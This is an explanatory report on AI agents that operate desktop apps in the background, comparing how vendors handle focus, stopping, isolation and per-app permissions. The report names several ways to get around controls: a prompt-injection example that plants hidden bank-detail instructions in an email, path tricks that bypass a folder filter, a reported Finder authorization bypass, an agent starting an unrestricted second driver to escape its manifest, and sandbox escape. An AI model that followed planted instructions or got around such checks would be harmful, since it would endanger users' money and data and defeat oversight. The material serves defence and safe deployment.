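# AI agents that operate desktop apps in the background: focus, visibility, stopping and app permissions

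## What background desktop agents are and what can go wrong

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates graphical applications by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. (*TClone* (2026), a paper on running many copies of a desktop at once, uses the term more broadly to include agents that work in terminals and filesystems.) The main use for such agents is software that can't be controlled any other way, such as an old bookkeeping package, an internal dashboard, or a design tool without an API (an interface through which other programs can send it commands). A more direct method is usually better when one exists. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for the company's Claude models, ranks the screen last, after direct connections to services such as Gmail and after the browser, because working through the screen is slower and more error-prone.

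A background desktop agent clicks and types in windows other than the one the user is working in. The user can write a letter while the agent fills in a form on the same computer, in the same logged-in session. Before April 2026, one of them usually had to wait.

### How an agent operates an application

The agent runs in a loop. Software on the user's computer captures the window, often as a screenshot, and sends it to the model along with the task. The model returns an action. A driver, the software between the model and the operating system, turns that action into input for the application. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer instead of an action.

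In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, the model is asked to type "penguin" into a search box. It replies with a list of two actions, a left click at a given point on the screen and then the text. The reply's "completed" status means only that the model has finished writing it, and the developer's software still has to carry out the actions. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends having the model write a short program instead, which can include many clicks, loops and conditions. This gets more done between checks of the screen, but more can also happen before anyone finds out that the first click missed.

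An agent can observe a window through screenshots or through the accessibility tree, the structured list of an application's buttons, text fields and other controls that the operating system exposes to assistive software such as screen readers. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, a hands-on review from April 2026, explains that OpenAI's agent relies mainly on this tree and falls back on screenshots and coordinates. With the tree, the agent can address "the Amount field" directly instead of aiming at a spot on the screen.

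Input is the harder part of operating an app in the background. A desktop normally has one application and window in front, called the foreground, which receives the user's typing. Focus determines which window, and which field in it, receives the next keystroke. Clicks and keystrokes generated by software are called synthetic input. Bonacci (2026), in *Inside macOS window internals*, the launch post for an open-source driver called Cua Driver, attributes the problem to a desktop having "one cursor and one keyboard for one focused window". The simplest synthetic click travels in the same stream as clicks from the physical mouse, so the user's pointer jumps to where the software clicks. The common workaround is to bring the target window to the front first, but this takes focus away from the window the user was working in.

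Background operation means operating an application without raising its window, moving the user's pointer or changing the user's focus. Foreground hijacking is when an agent takes the foreground, focus or pointer from the user without being asked to.

On a Mac, the agent needs the Screen Recording permission to capture what windows show and the Accessibility permission to click, type and scroll. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the documentation for its Codex agent, distinguishes these operating system permissions from app approvals, the prompts in which the agent's own software requests permission to use a particular app, such as Mail or Numbers. macOS grants each permission to the agent's program as a whole, so any restriction to particular apps depends on the vendor's software to enforce it.

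### From taking over the screen to working behind it

Anthropic's first desktop control for Claude followed the older arrangement. *Claude Can Now Click, Type, and Work Across Your Desktop* (Ticong, 2026) reported on 24 March 2026 that Claude used the mouse, keyboard and screen whenever it had no direct connection to a service. Bonacci's company, Cua, then recommended isolated virtual machines and containers, and did not encourage customers to run agents on their own desktops.

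On 16 April 2026, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced background computer use on macOS. Codex, until then mainly a coding agent, got its own cursor, and OpenAI said several agents could work on one Mac in parallel without interfering with the user's work in other apps. The technology came from Sky, a Mac app whose makers OpenAI had acquired. On 23 April, Bonacci released an early version of Cua Driver to let any model do the same.

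Background operation came less smoothly to Windows. Cua's *Week of May 18, 2026* (2026), a set of release notes, lists clicks, hotkeys and text entry that leave the user's foreground window alone. OpenAI's own feature reached Windows at the end of May, but according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026), Codex moves the pointer there and cannot work in the background while the user stays in the same Windows session. OpenAI left out the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland at launch. *Now in Europe*, a changelog post from June, announced the feature in those places on both systems.

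Anthropic followed at the start of September. AlternativeTo's *Claude can work in background windows on macOS desktops* (2026) reported on the 4th that the feature was available for macOS 15 or later. On 1 October, GitHub (2026) put computer use for Copilot, its coding assistant, into public preview and demonstrated it working through an expense report in Safari. GitHub promises that Copilot will ask before it controls an app, but makes no promise in the announcement about whether it will stay in the background.

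OpenAI's feature is now also part of the ChatGPT desktop app, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists the same two macOS permissions for it. Anthropic has two versions. The desktop app works behind the user's windows by default, while the terminal version hides the user's other apps until Claude has finished its turn, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. Cua now covers three operating systems and can work in the background "when the app and platform support it". The table uses the makers' own descriptions, except for the Windows limit on OpenAI's feature, which comes from The Tech Outlook.

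| Product | Systems | Background operation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer use (Codex, ChatGPT desktop app) | macOS, Windows | Yes on macOS; not on Windows at its launch there in May 2026 |
| Claude Cowork and Claude Code in the Claude desktop app | macOS, Windows | Default on macOS 15 or later; Anthropic describes none for Windows |
| Claude Code in the terminal | macOS | No, it hides the user's other apps |
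| Cua Driver | macOS, Windows, Linux | Depends on the app and the platform |
| GitHub Copilot | macOS, Windows | Not stated |

Background agents are useful because people can keep using their computers while the agents work. The MacStories reviewer asked Codex to look through Slack, a social media app and a news reader for anything interesting, and dealt with email while the agent's cursors scrolled through all three. Another job, in which Codex installed and tested dozens of shortcuts in Apple's Shortcuts app, was still running after six hours. These examples come from one enthusiastic reviewer who wrote the day after release and had previewed Sky the year before, though the reviewer also called Codex slower than a skilled person. That slowness is easier to tolerate when the agent runs in the background. An agent that held the mouse for six hours would take up the user's working day, while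 one running behind another window disrupts the user far less and still lets them respond when it needs an approval.

### One task and four failures

For example, a user might ask an agent to copy three invoice amounts from a supplier's email into an accounting app, then turn to a letter in a word processor. The letter is in the foreground and has the focus, while the email and the accounting app are behind it. The agent captures the mail window, reads the first amount, 1,450.00, finds the Amount field in the accounting app, types the figure, looks at the window again and clicks Save. It then does the same for the other two amounts.

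OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* recommends the feature for this kind of work and gives "copying details from one place to another" as an example. Anthropic is more cautious and strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts, so it may already consider Claude unsuitable for working on a company's books.

The user's keystrokes may go to the app the agent is operating. If an accounting app jumps to the front while the user is typing a letter, the next few words go into the Amount field, and the Enter key meant to start a new paragraph saves the entry. The agent's typing can also land in the user's app, putting 1,450.00 in the middle of the letter. Users have reported similar problems with the code editor Cursor. In the forum thread *Composer hijacks focus*, a user describes typing in a terminal when the editor's agent took the focus to ask for confirmation, twice,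 each time just as the user pressed Enter. Another thread, *An agent finishing shouldn't silently change active window*, describes the window switching while the user is typing because a second agent has finished. The maker replied that this is a known bug but gave no date for a complete fix. These are anecdotes about an editor's own windows and don't show how often a desktop driver does the same. For its Mac feature, Anthropic claims only that Claude "generally waits" while the user is typing.

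The agent might instead leave the letter alone but make a mistake the user doesn't see. It might book all three invoices to the wrong supplier, and the user would find out from a payment reminder weeks later. *Sidekick* (2026), a paper on how people multitask with computer-use agents, found that agents running in the background lacked clear signals of progress or completion.

A user who notices the first wrong entry and presses stop may still be too late to prevent the second. The model may still be writing a reply, the driver may be partway through a list of actions, or the accounting app may have already accepted a click. According to OpenAI's documentation, the user can stop a task at any time. Anthropic says the Esc key in its terminal version aborts the current action "immediately", but gives no measured stopping time. If the agent saves the second entry before the stop takes effect,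 stopping does not undo it.

Finally, the agent can reach a personal app unrelated to the job. For example, if it can't find the third amount in the email, it may guess that the supplier texted it and open Messages. Even if it opens nothing, a screenshot can capture a bank statement that the user left on the screen. Anthropic warns that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in the approved apps, including other people's private information. Per-app permission also leaves a gap here, because clicking a link in an approved mail app can open Chrome, which the user never approved. Anthropic can keep the Chrome window out of Claude's view but cannot stop the link from opening. In a browser, the agent has the user's log-ins, and OpenAI cautions that websites may treat its clicks and form submissions as the user's own.

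### Three causes behind the same wrong figure

You can't tell from a wrong amount in the accounts what caused it. The model may have made a mistake, the driver may have carried out a correct action incorrectly, or an attacker may have planted instructions in the email.

A model can misread 1,450 as 1,540, or it can look at the wrong thing. *OpenGCUA* (2026), which describes an open set of tools for computer use, gives the example of an agent that should inspect a product page in the background but requests a screenshot of the whole desktop and gets an unrelated login page. It proposes tying every observation and action to a chosen window or tab, whatever the user has in front. Sharing a desktop makes such errors more likely because things change while the model is still reasoning. For example, the user might open the accounting app to check a balance, and the agent's next click then lands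 on a form that was not there when the agent looked. These errors can happen without an attacker, and the harm can be severe. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines the serious cases.

Faults in the driver are easier to overlook, because the model did everything right. Cua (2026) lists several that it repaired in its July release notes. On Windows, background actions had reported success when the input never arrived, and background typing had replaced the contents of a field instead of adding to them. On macOS, the driver had to start clearing stale modifier keys before it typed, since a Command key that still counts as pressed can turn ordinary letters into shortcuts. The false report of success is probably the worst of these faults, because the model bases its next step on it and goes on to Save when the amount isn't in the field. Cua's *Week of August 3, 2026* (2026)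 lists a similar repair for macOS, which makes the driver report the delivery of keys truthfully. Cua deserves credit for making these lists public, since a closed driver can have the same faults without any outsider knowing.

Prompt injection is text or images placed in content the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. In the example, it could be a line in the supplier's email, in white text on a white background, asking for new bank details in the supplier's record. If the agent complies, the next payment goes to a thief, even though the model read the line accurately and the driver delivered every keystroke. OpenAI tells developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted, so that no text in a page or document can grant a permission. Anthropic's software scans for signs of injection while Claude uses the computer, but the company acknowledges that no safeguards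 are perfect. Measured success rates for these attacks are in the discussion of approvals.

These failures need different fixes, because a flawless driver doesn't protect against a doctored email, and a more careful model can't correct a keystroke that the driver misreports. To find out which failure occurred, someone needs to compare what the model requested, what the driver delivered and what the application then contained. If the model requested 1,540, the likely cause is the model or the email. If it requested 1,450 but the field contains a different figure, the likely cause is the driver or the user's own typing.

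### What the user no longer sees

An agent that takes over the pointer gets in the user's way, but it also lets the user see what it is doing. The user can watch the pointer move, windows come forward and numbers appear in fields, and can grab the mouse if something looks wrong. Bonacci advertises that Cua Driver works without moving the cursor, changing the focus or switching the Mac to another desktop. As background operation improves, the user has fewer signs that something is operating the computer.

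Makers have put back some signs that the agent is working. Codex's virtual cursor wiggles while the model is thinking, but a user whose letter covers the accounting app won't see it. Anthropic's terminal version shows a notification when Claude first uses the computer in each turn and another when it is done. Anthropic also advises users to monitor Claude's work, especially early on, which is hard to reconcile with a mode designed to let them look elsewhere.

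Checking the agent's work afterwards only partly substitutes for watching it. The agent worked in the user's session, so the accounting app has no obvious way to distinguish its entries from the user's. OpenAI notes that changes made through desktop apps may not appear in Codex's review pane until the app saves them to disk. OpenAI also offers an opt-in setting that lets Codex operate apps after the Mac has locked and covers every display while it does so.

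## Choosing which desktop the agent works on

The agent that copies invoice amounts can work on the user's own desktop, either while the user is present or after the user has locked the screen and left. It can also have its own account and session on the same computer, or work on a different computer, usually a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) or a desktop rented in the cloud. This choice comes before app permissions and approvals because it determines what the agent can reach if it makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction.

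The table compares what the agent and the user share in each case. It is based on the makers' descriptions where they exist. The last two columns describe the situation before anyone signs the agent in to the user's accounts.

| | User's desktop, user present | User's desktop, locked | Separate account and session | Virtual machine or cloud desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Same desktop, so the driver has to keep the two apart | Same desktop, but only the agent is using it | Separate | Separate |
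| Clipboard | Shared | Shared | Separate | Separate, unless the software links the two |
| Files | Whatever the allowed apps can open | Whatever the allowed apps can open | The agent's own, public folders, and any the user grants | Its own disk and any folder the user connects |
| Logged-in accounts | All those in the allowed apps | All those in the allowed apps | None | None |
| Input devices | The user's mouse and keyboard stay live | Touching them locks the Mac again | Separate | Separate |

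Running an agent in the background helps keep it from taking focus or interfering with the user's mouse and keyboard, but it doesn't limit the harm the agent can do. That depends on which files and logged-in accounts the agent can reach. For example, an agent that doesn't interrupt the user's typing can still have access to the whole mailbox.

### The user's desktop with the user present

The shared desktop needs almost no preparation. In the invoice example, the mail app is already signed in and the accounting app is already open to the right company. OpenAI recommends computer use for jobs that span several apps and for looking things up in an app that has no plugin.

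Even a driver that never takes the focus shares the clipboard with the user. OpenAI's agent can read and change the clipboard while working in an app. If the user copies a password just before the agent pastes an invoice number, the agent can paste the password into the accounts instead.

The browser causes a similar conflict, so OpenAI suggests telling Codex to use a different one if the user wants to keep browsing. A browser the user has never used also isn't signed in to anything, so the agent only gets the log-ins the user adds for the job, a benefit OpenAI doesn't mention.

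Anthropic says, "Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications." A sandbox limits what a program can reach. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) describes Claude Cowork as running the agent inside a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, with a list of permitted network addresses. That virtual machine contains the code Claude runs, but when Claude clicks in the user's mail app, it is working outside the virtual machine. The only remaining protections are Anthropic's per-app permission, its blocklist and Claude's own training, and Anthropic warns users not to rely on the training as a substitute for blocking sensitive apps.

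The user's presence is therefore an important safeguard. OpenAI asks users to stay for anything that involves payments, passwords, or account and security settings, and to cancel if Codex starts on the wrong window. This is hard to do when that window is hidden behind a letter the user is writing. On a Mac, Claude users can switch from background work to "Full control" in the computer use settings, and Claude then takes over the screen. For five minutes of sensitive work, being able to see every click is probably worth losing the use of the computer.

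### The same desktop while it is locked

In May 2026, OpenAI added an option called Locked Use to Codex on the Mac. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* reported that users could send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate apps while the Mac was locked and its screen was off. According to heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state*, users previously had to leave the Mac unlocked for this, so anyone in the room could have used it.

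Locked Use is off until the user enables it. Codex then installs an authorization plug-in, an Apple mechanism that lets other software take part in unlocking the Mac. OpenAI describes what happens next:

1. The user starts a task from a connected device after the Mac has locked.
2. When the task needs an app, Codex checks that the unlock attempt belongs to an active, trusted turn of computer use.
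3. The Mac unlocks temporarily. Codex covers every display and blocks anyone at the machine from using it.
4. If Codex detects a key press or pointer movement at the Mac, it locks the Mac again. It won't unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand.

The authorisation is short-lived and applies only to the current unlock attempt, though OpenAI doesn't say how long it lasts. Outside that window, Codex refuses to unlock the Mac. OpenAI says other apps and local processes can't use the authorisation to unlock the Mac. Codex's usual limits still apply, so it can't operate terminal apps or Codex itself, enter an administrator's credentials, or approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts.

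At launch, Locked Use was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Computer use became available there in June, and users can check the Codex settings to see whether Locked Use came with it.

Running the agent while the owner is away avoids some problems. Nobody is typing, so the agent and the owner can't send keystrokes to each other's windows. People passing the desk can't read the screen or use the machine. The owner can also use apps, files and log-ins that exist only on that Mac, for example to export a drawing from a design tool while on a train.

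But the lock only keeps out people who are physically there. An email with planted instructions works just as well on a locked Mac, and the owner's full desktop is still running behind the covered displays, with every account signed in. The owner might have noticed the wrong supplier while sitting at the Mac, but now has only a phone to follow the job on. Approval prompts are also more annoying when they hold up a job at home, so people have a reason to choose "Always allow" for more apps than they should.

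A colleague who bumps the mouse can stop the agent halfway through a form, and the work then has to wait until the owner returns. This is the right way for the feature to fail, but it makes Locked Use unreliable for long jobs. Locked Use also involves a new piece of software in unlocking the Mac, and the assurances about that software come from the company that wrote it. heise advises users to think carefully before turning Locked Use on.

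Locked Use is best for a short job whose result the user is waiting for and can undo. It isn't suited to payments or password changes, because OpenAI wants the user present for those. Anthropic lets Claude keep working while the user steps away, but the computer has to stay awake with the Claude app open. Anthropic describes no equivalent of Locked Use.

### A separate account on the same PC

Microsoft gives the agent its own account and desktop. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced this design in October 2025 for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls through Windows apps. The agent has a standard account, without administrator rights, and works in an "agent workspace". This workspace runs as a separate Windows session, much as if a second person had logged in to the PC. As a known issue, a user who shuts down while Copilot is busy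 may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced the rollout on 17 November 2025 to Windows Insiders (testers of early Windows versions) outside the European Economic Area. The setting is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the PC.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the help page for the workspace, lists six folders in the user's profile that an agent may request access to: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first version, turning on the setting gave agents read and write access to all six. By December, newer test builds asked for consent and let the user choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, ask every time or never allow it.

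The user still has to allow or refuse access to all six folders as a group, so an agent that needs one invoice from Downloads can also change everything in Documents if the user agrees. The agent can open public folders without asking, and it can use any app installed for all users of the PC. To keep an app away from the agent, an administrator has to install that app only for specific users.

Microsoft warns that prompt injection can lead to stolen data or installed malware, and it doesn't claim that the workspace prevents such attacks. It also warns that models can produce unexpected results, and tells people to understand the security implications before they turn the feature on. It told Insiders to "monitor their work closely".

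In June 2026, Microsoft extended the idea to other companies' agents with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), described in *Windows platform security for AI agents*. Developers use these tools to specify what an agent may use, and Windows enforces those limits. One option, session isolation, separates the agent's desktop, clipboard, input devices and account from the user's. Microsoft says this reduces the risk of fake windows and of input injection or data leaks between sessions. The initial release supported only "non-interactive sessions", which presumably excluded agents that need to click through apps.

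Microsoft argues in its announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC) that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". MXC keeps the limits outside the agent's control, so a model that makes a mistake can't give itself access to another folder. This is the main difference from Claude's and Codex's app permissions on a Mac, which each vendor's own software enforces.

Holmwood read the code that Microsoft published in June. For session isolation, MXC has Windows create a new account for the agent, shares the requested folders with it, runs the work and then deletes the account. Because Windows treats the agent as a different user, it can't normally open the user's own profile, personal settings or stored secrets. But Microsoft wrote in its notes with the code that no MXC profile should yet count as a security boundary. Sharing a folder also shared everything inside it, so Microsoft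 had added a temporary filter to stop anyone from sharing a whole drive by accident. Comments in the code list ways to write a folder's path that would bypass the filter. Holmwood did not test whether the isolation held, and Microsoft may have fixed these problems since.

### Whether Microsoft's design has left preview

MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* says that the session containers in that release have their own account, graphical environment and clipboard, and that agents can interact with apps in them, so the June limit to non-interactive sessions seems to be gone. There is no sign that the original agent workspace has left preview. Microsoft's help page for it, whose last dated update is from December 2025, still calls it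 a preview, and Clubic mentions it only as a forerunner of MXC.

According to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), Microsoft has also postponed central policies for IT departments and the identity controls that would separate an agent's activity from an employee's across a company.

Although MXC is generally available, agents on a given PC may still run uncontained. Clubic points out that MXC protects only the apps that adopt it, and only during the tasks those apps isolate. Codex and GitHub Copilot support it, while support in Claude Code is still planned.

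An agent that supports MXC may still click on the user's desktop. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives a coding example in which the agent runs in the user's session and only its tool calls and code run in containers. Codex is listed as an MXC partner, but The Tech Outlook reported that it worked on the active desktop at its Windows launch, so the listing doesn't prove that its clicks happen in a separate session.

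Anyone relying on the separation should check which account the operated app runs under. One informal way is to start a harmless task and open the Details tab in Windows Task Manager, which can show the user name for each running program. If the accounting app is running under the user's name, the agent is working in the user's session.

### A virtual machine or cloud desktop

A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an agent that gets around the separation between Windows accounts still has to break out of the machine. Microsoft gives this as a reason for its work on micro-VMs, lightweight virtual machines for riskier jobs, and cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Clubic reports that the micro-VMs were still experimental in October.

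Several complete desktops are already available. Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft described as generally available in June, runs the agent on a cloud PC that the customer's IT department manages. Microsoft says that if an attacker takes over the agent, the damage stays within a disposable cloud machine. Cua offers isolated cloud desktops, called Cua Sandbox, alongside its driver for existing computers. Windows includes Windows Sandbox, which opens a temporary virtual machine.

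In the MXC code that Holmwood examined, the Windows Sandbox set-up still gives the virtual machine access to the network and to three folders on the host computer, one of which it can write to. The agent can't browse the rest of the user's disk, but it can send whatever it has been given to anywhere on the internet.

An agent with its own desktop also doesn't need to work in the background, because nobody else is using the screen. It can take the foreground and move the pointer freely. This matters most for agents that need the foreground, such as Codex on Windows. Session containers exist only on Windows, so Mac users who want strong separation will usually need a virtual machine, a cloud desktop or a second computer.

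### What isolation takes away

An isolated agent loses access to most of what made the user's desktop useful. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, a tool running in an agent session can't directly reach the user's files, settings, credentials, or open apps and windows. In the invoice example, the agent would start without the mailbox, the accounting log-in or the half-finished entry on the screen.

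Some of the most appealing uses depend on the user's own files, which an empty cloud desktop doesn't have. In a demonstration covered by Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y envíe archivos propios* (2026), Copilot found tax documents in several folders, renamed them, packed them into one file and prepared an email to the user's accountant.

The user can give the agent these things back, but each one brings back some of the risk. If the agent signs in to the user's mailbox from a virtual machine, a planted instruction can do the same damage there as it could from the shared desktop. The mail provider will also treat the agent's messages as the user's, whichever Windows account they came from.

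Permissions can also be broader than they look. According to Microsoft's pre-release documentation, users give consent to read their files to the app they are talking to, and every tool server that app uses gets the same access. A user who agrees because one tool needs a document may also be giving several other tools access to it.

Finding the right permissions also takes time. Clubic notes that an agent can get stuck because it lacks access to a file or service it needs. MXC can record attempts to use resources that haven't been permitted, either blocking them ("Learning" mode) or allowing them ("Permissive" mode). These records are available only for process containers on Windows, which restrict a single program and don't give it a separate desktop. Someone setting up a session container for a desktop agent will have to find the missing permissions by trial and error.

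Isolation is therefore most useful when the job needs few of the user's own files and accounts. If the agent needs the mailbox, the browser and much of the documents folder, moving the agent to a separate desktop adds a lot of work for little protection.

### Three tasks

Suppose a developer wants an agent to find out why new users get stuck on an app's welcome screens. OpenAI lists this kind of testing as a good use of Codex on the developer's own Mac, which is fine for a quick look. A virtual machine is better for repeated tests because welcome screens usually appear only the first time an app opens, and restoring a saved copy of a clean machine brings them back. Isolation has few drawbacks here because the agent needs only the app and a made-up account. It also protects the developer from the unfinished app, which may crash or take over the foreground by itself. The exception is a fault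 that depends on real hardware, which a virtual machine may not reproduce. For example, the Windows Sandbox set-up in MXC turns off graphics acceleration, so a drawing bug might not appear there. For a web app that runs on the developer's machine, OpenAI recommends starting with Codex's built-in browser.

A parent who wants an agent to fill in a school registration form using details from several private emails should let it use the shared desktop and stay at the computer while it works. The job takes a few minutes, and the agent needs access to the mailbox, which is also what most needs protecting. Signing in to the mailbox on a virtual machine would protect the parent's other files but leave the mailbox just as exposed.

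The parent can reduce the risk by opening the right messages and closing everything else before the agent starts, so that it doesn't search through mail from strangers. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude with apps that contain other people's personal information, and almost any mailbox contains some. To follow that advice, the parent can save the few relevant messages as files and give the agent only those. In either case, the parent should read the form and press Submit themselves.

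Nightly data entry needs a different arrangement. Suppose a small company wants an agent to copy the day's delivery notes into an old warehouse program while the office is empty. Locked Use would leave the owner's email and every other signed-in account on the machine unattended for hours, and one touch of the mouse would stop the job until morning. OpenAI describes Locked Use for tasks that someone starts from another device, and doesn't mention a nightly schedule.

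The agent should have its own desktop for this, with its own log-in to the warehouse program and access to one folder of delivery notes. The job is the same every night, so the company only has to set this up once. A cloud desktop is the simpler choice if the program will run there, because it works even with agents that need the foreground. If the program depends on the office network or on equipment attached to the PC, the company can use a session container instead, provided the chosen agent actually clicks inside it. The warehouse program should let the agent's log-in create only draft entries. The program's records will then show which entries came from the agent, and an employee can check them against the delivery notes in the morning.

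## Limiting which apps the agent can see and operate

The agent in the invoice example needs only the mail program and the accounting program, but macOS can't restrict it to those two. The Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions cover every app, so users can't use System Settings to let Codex read Mail but not Messages.

These permissions may apply to a broader program than the agent. Claude Code's terminal version runs inside a terminal app, and when screen capture fails, Anthropic tells users to check that the terminal app is on the Screen Recording list. Other programs that the user starts from that terminal can usually capture the screen too. Claude doesn't need this step on Windows, where turning on the computer use setting completes the setup, according to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the reference for Claude Code in the Claude desktop app.

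Makers therefore add their own per-app permissions. An app allowlist is the set of apps an agent may see or operate, and the agent's software refuses all others. When the model requests a click, the software must identify which app would receive it, check the list, and then deliver the click, ask the user or refuse. It must do this for every action, because the app in front can change between a click and the next keystroke. It must also hide the windows of apps that aren't on the list from the model.

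TechFinitive's hands-on review, *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, describes both layers. The reviewer had given ChatGPT permission to use any app, but it still asked before acting in a particular app. macOS then required separate approval before ChatGPT could control Keynote, Apple's presentation program. This was probably the Automation permission, which covers scripted commands from one program to another. macOS requests that permission for each app, but the permission doesn't restrict clicks and keystrokes sent through Accessibility.

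### Approvals in Claude, Codex and OpenWork

The first time Claude needs to use an app, a prompt lets the user choose "Allow for this session" or "Deny". Approval lasts until the session ends, or for 30 minutes if the session came from Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone. In the terminal version, one prompt can cover several apps and also lists extra permissions, such as clipboard access.

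Anthropic attaches warnings to some apps, but the warnings don't block anything. It labels terminals and code editors "Equivalent to shell access", meaning that whoever controls them can run any command the user could. Finder's warning is that it can read or write any file, and System Settings also has a warning.

Claude also has three control tiers, which depend on the type of app:

- Browsers and trading platforms are view-only. Claude can see them in screenshots.
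- Terminals and code editors are click-only. Claude can click and scroll, but it can't type or use keyboard shortcuts.
- Everything else gets full control, including typing and dragging.

The user can't change the tiers. The click-only tier prevents Claude from typing a command, but clicking a Run button in a code editor can still start a program. Mail gets full control, so someone who only wants Claude to read an invoice also has to let it write and send messages. Finder apparently also gets full control, despite its warning.

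Users of the desktop app can also put apps on a "Denied apps" list, and Claude's software then blocks access to those apps without asking the user. The terminal version doesn't have this list yet.

Codex has simpler app permissions. It asks before using an app, and OpenAI describes no view-only or click-only level, so Codex can both see and operate any app the user approves. The user can choose "Always allow", which lasts until they remove the app from the list in settings. Codex refuses to operate terminals or itself because a command typed into a terminal window could bypass the sandbox and approval settings that apply to its own shell commands.

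On enterprise plans, an administrator can decide which apps the agent may use. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes a default of Allow or Block for all apps, followed by rules for individual ones. If two rules conflict, Block takes precedence. For ordinary Windows programs, a rule has to match the verified publisher and product details, so renaming another program to "accounting.exe" doesn't make it an allowed app. Codex processes policies from top to bottom, and a policy set to "Stops after match" makes it skip everything below, including the company-wide baseline. A policy for the finance team could therefore accidentally switch off the company's block on messaging apps. Administrators can preview the policy for a chosen user, which should reveal the problem before they save it.

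OpenWork, an agent app that lets users choose their model provider, has the narrowest approvals of the three. According to OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps*, the user approves one window and chooses whether the agent may read it, use the controls in its accessibility tree, or use the mouse and keyboard with the window in front. Each approval lasts for one session of at most 15 minutes. OpenWork doesn't allow access to terminals, system permission settings or itself.

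This suits the invoice job quite well, because the agent can read the email but can't reply to it. The drawback is that the user gets another prompt whenever the agent changes app. The agent should read all three amounts before it moves to the accounting program, or the user will have to approve each return to the email. OpenWork's desktop control is also only a preview for the Mac.

### Whether Claude can see trading apps

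Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about trading apps. The Cowork help page lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps as blocked by default, while the Claude Code documentation puts trading platforms in the view-only tier. A difference between the two products can't fully explain this, because the help page also covers Claude Code in the desktop app.

No published explanation settles which description is right. Under either one, Claude can't click or type in a trading app, so it can't place an order there. It may still be able to see the user's holdings, and the safe assumption is that it can. Users of the desktop app can add the trading app to "Denied apps", and users of the terminal version can quit the trading app before they start. To find out what a particular installation does, a user can open the trading app with a practice account, ask Claude to describe the window,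 and see whether it gets a picture.

### What the software enforces and what depends on training

The approvals, tiers and denied list are checks in Anthropic's software. A planted email may lead the model to try to open Messages, but it doesn't add Messages to the list of approved apps.

Other protections depend on how the model behaves. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, modifying or deleting files, trading stocks, entering sensitive data and gathering facial images. In the invoice job, the user has approved the accounting program, so the app list doesn't stop Claude from clicking Pay instead of Save. Only Claude's training and Anthropic's scan for prompt injection might prevent that. The scan is separate software, but it assesses each case and can miss an attack.

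Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* promises that Cowork will always ask before it permanently deletes a file. But the same guide warns that computer use works "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools", so the prompt may not appear if Claude empties the Bin by clicking in Finder. Anyone who relies on the prompt can test this with a file they don't need.

Software that enforces app limits can also have bugs. In *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS*, Jha reported a flaw in Claude Code's per-app checks. Anthropic rated the flaw High and fixed it in version 2.1.243 in August 2026. It's worth keeping the agent up to date and testing that it refuses what it should.

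### Cua's deny-by-default manifest

Cua Driver serves developers who connect their own model, and it leaves more of the decision to them. Cua's *Set permissions* describes three modes:

- Standard mode is the default. The agent can observe, click and type in any app without a prompt. It needs a separate grant to attach to a browser profile where the user is logged in, and it can't close programs that the driver didn't start.
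- Bounded mode is for agents that run unattended. It requires a capability manifest, a file that lists the permitted tools and apps. Anything in the file runs without a prompt, and the driver refuses everything else.
- Unrestricted mode skips Cua's approval checks and has no protection against prompt injection. Cua intends it for disposable or fully trusted machines.

Someone who starts the driver without options therefore has no app list. This is easy to miss, especially for users coming from Claude or Codex, where the prompts appear automatically.

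In bounded mode, a call is allowed only if the tool, such as `click` or `type_text`, and every app, file or website it touches are on the list. Administrators and users can add policy files that also restrict the call's arguments, such as how much text the agent may type at once. Each layer can only narrow what the others allow. The driver reads these rules when it starts, and the agent can't change them through a tool call. If the manifest or its approval is missing, the driver doesn't start, which is better than silently falling back to standard mode.

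Cua acknowledges that its checks don't cover other code running under the same user account. An agent that also has a shell tool might start a second driver in standard mode, so the manifest offers little protection unless the developer restricts the shell too. Cua also acknowledges that the policies don't filter what a permitted call returns. If the agent is allowed to read the mail window, it gets the whole window, including any instructions an attacker has planted there.

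The table compares the four designs as their makers describe them.

| | Claude desktop app | Codex | OpenWork | Cua Driver, bounded mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone approves | An app | An app | One window | A file of tools and apps |
| How long it lasts | One session, or 30 minutes through Dispatch | Until removal, with "Always allow" | One session, up to 15 minutes | Until the time limit in the file |
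| Levels of control | Three, fixed by type of app | None described | Three, chosen by the user | Depends on the tools listed |
| Terminals | Click-only, with a warning | Refused | Refused | Refused unless listed |

### How harm gets past an app list

An app list determines where the agent's clicks and keystrokes can go. It doesn't control what the apps then do to each other.

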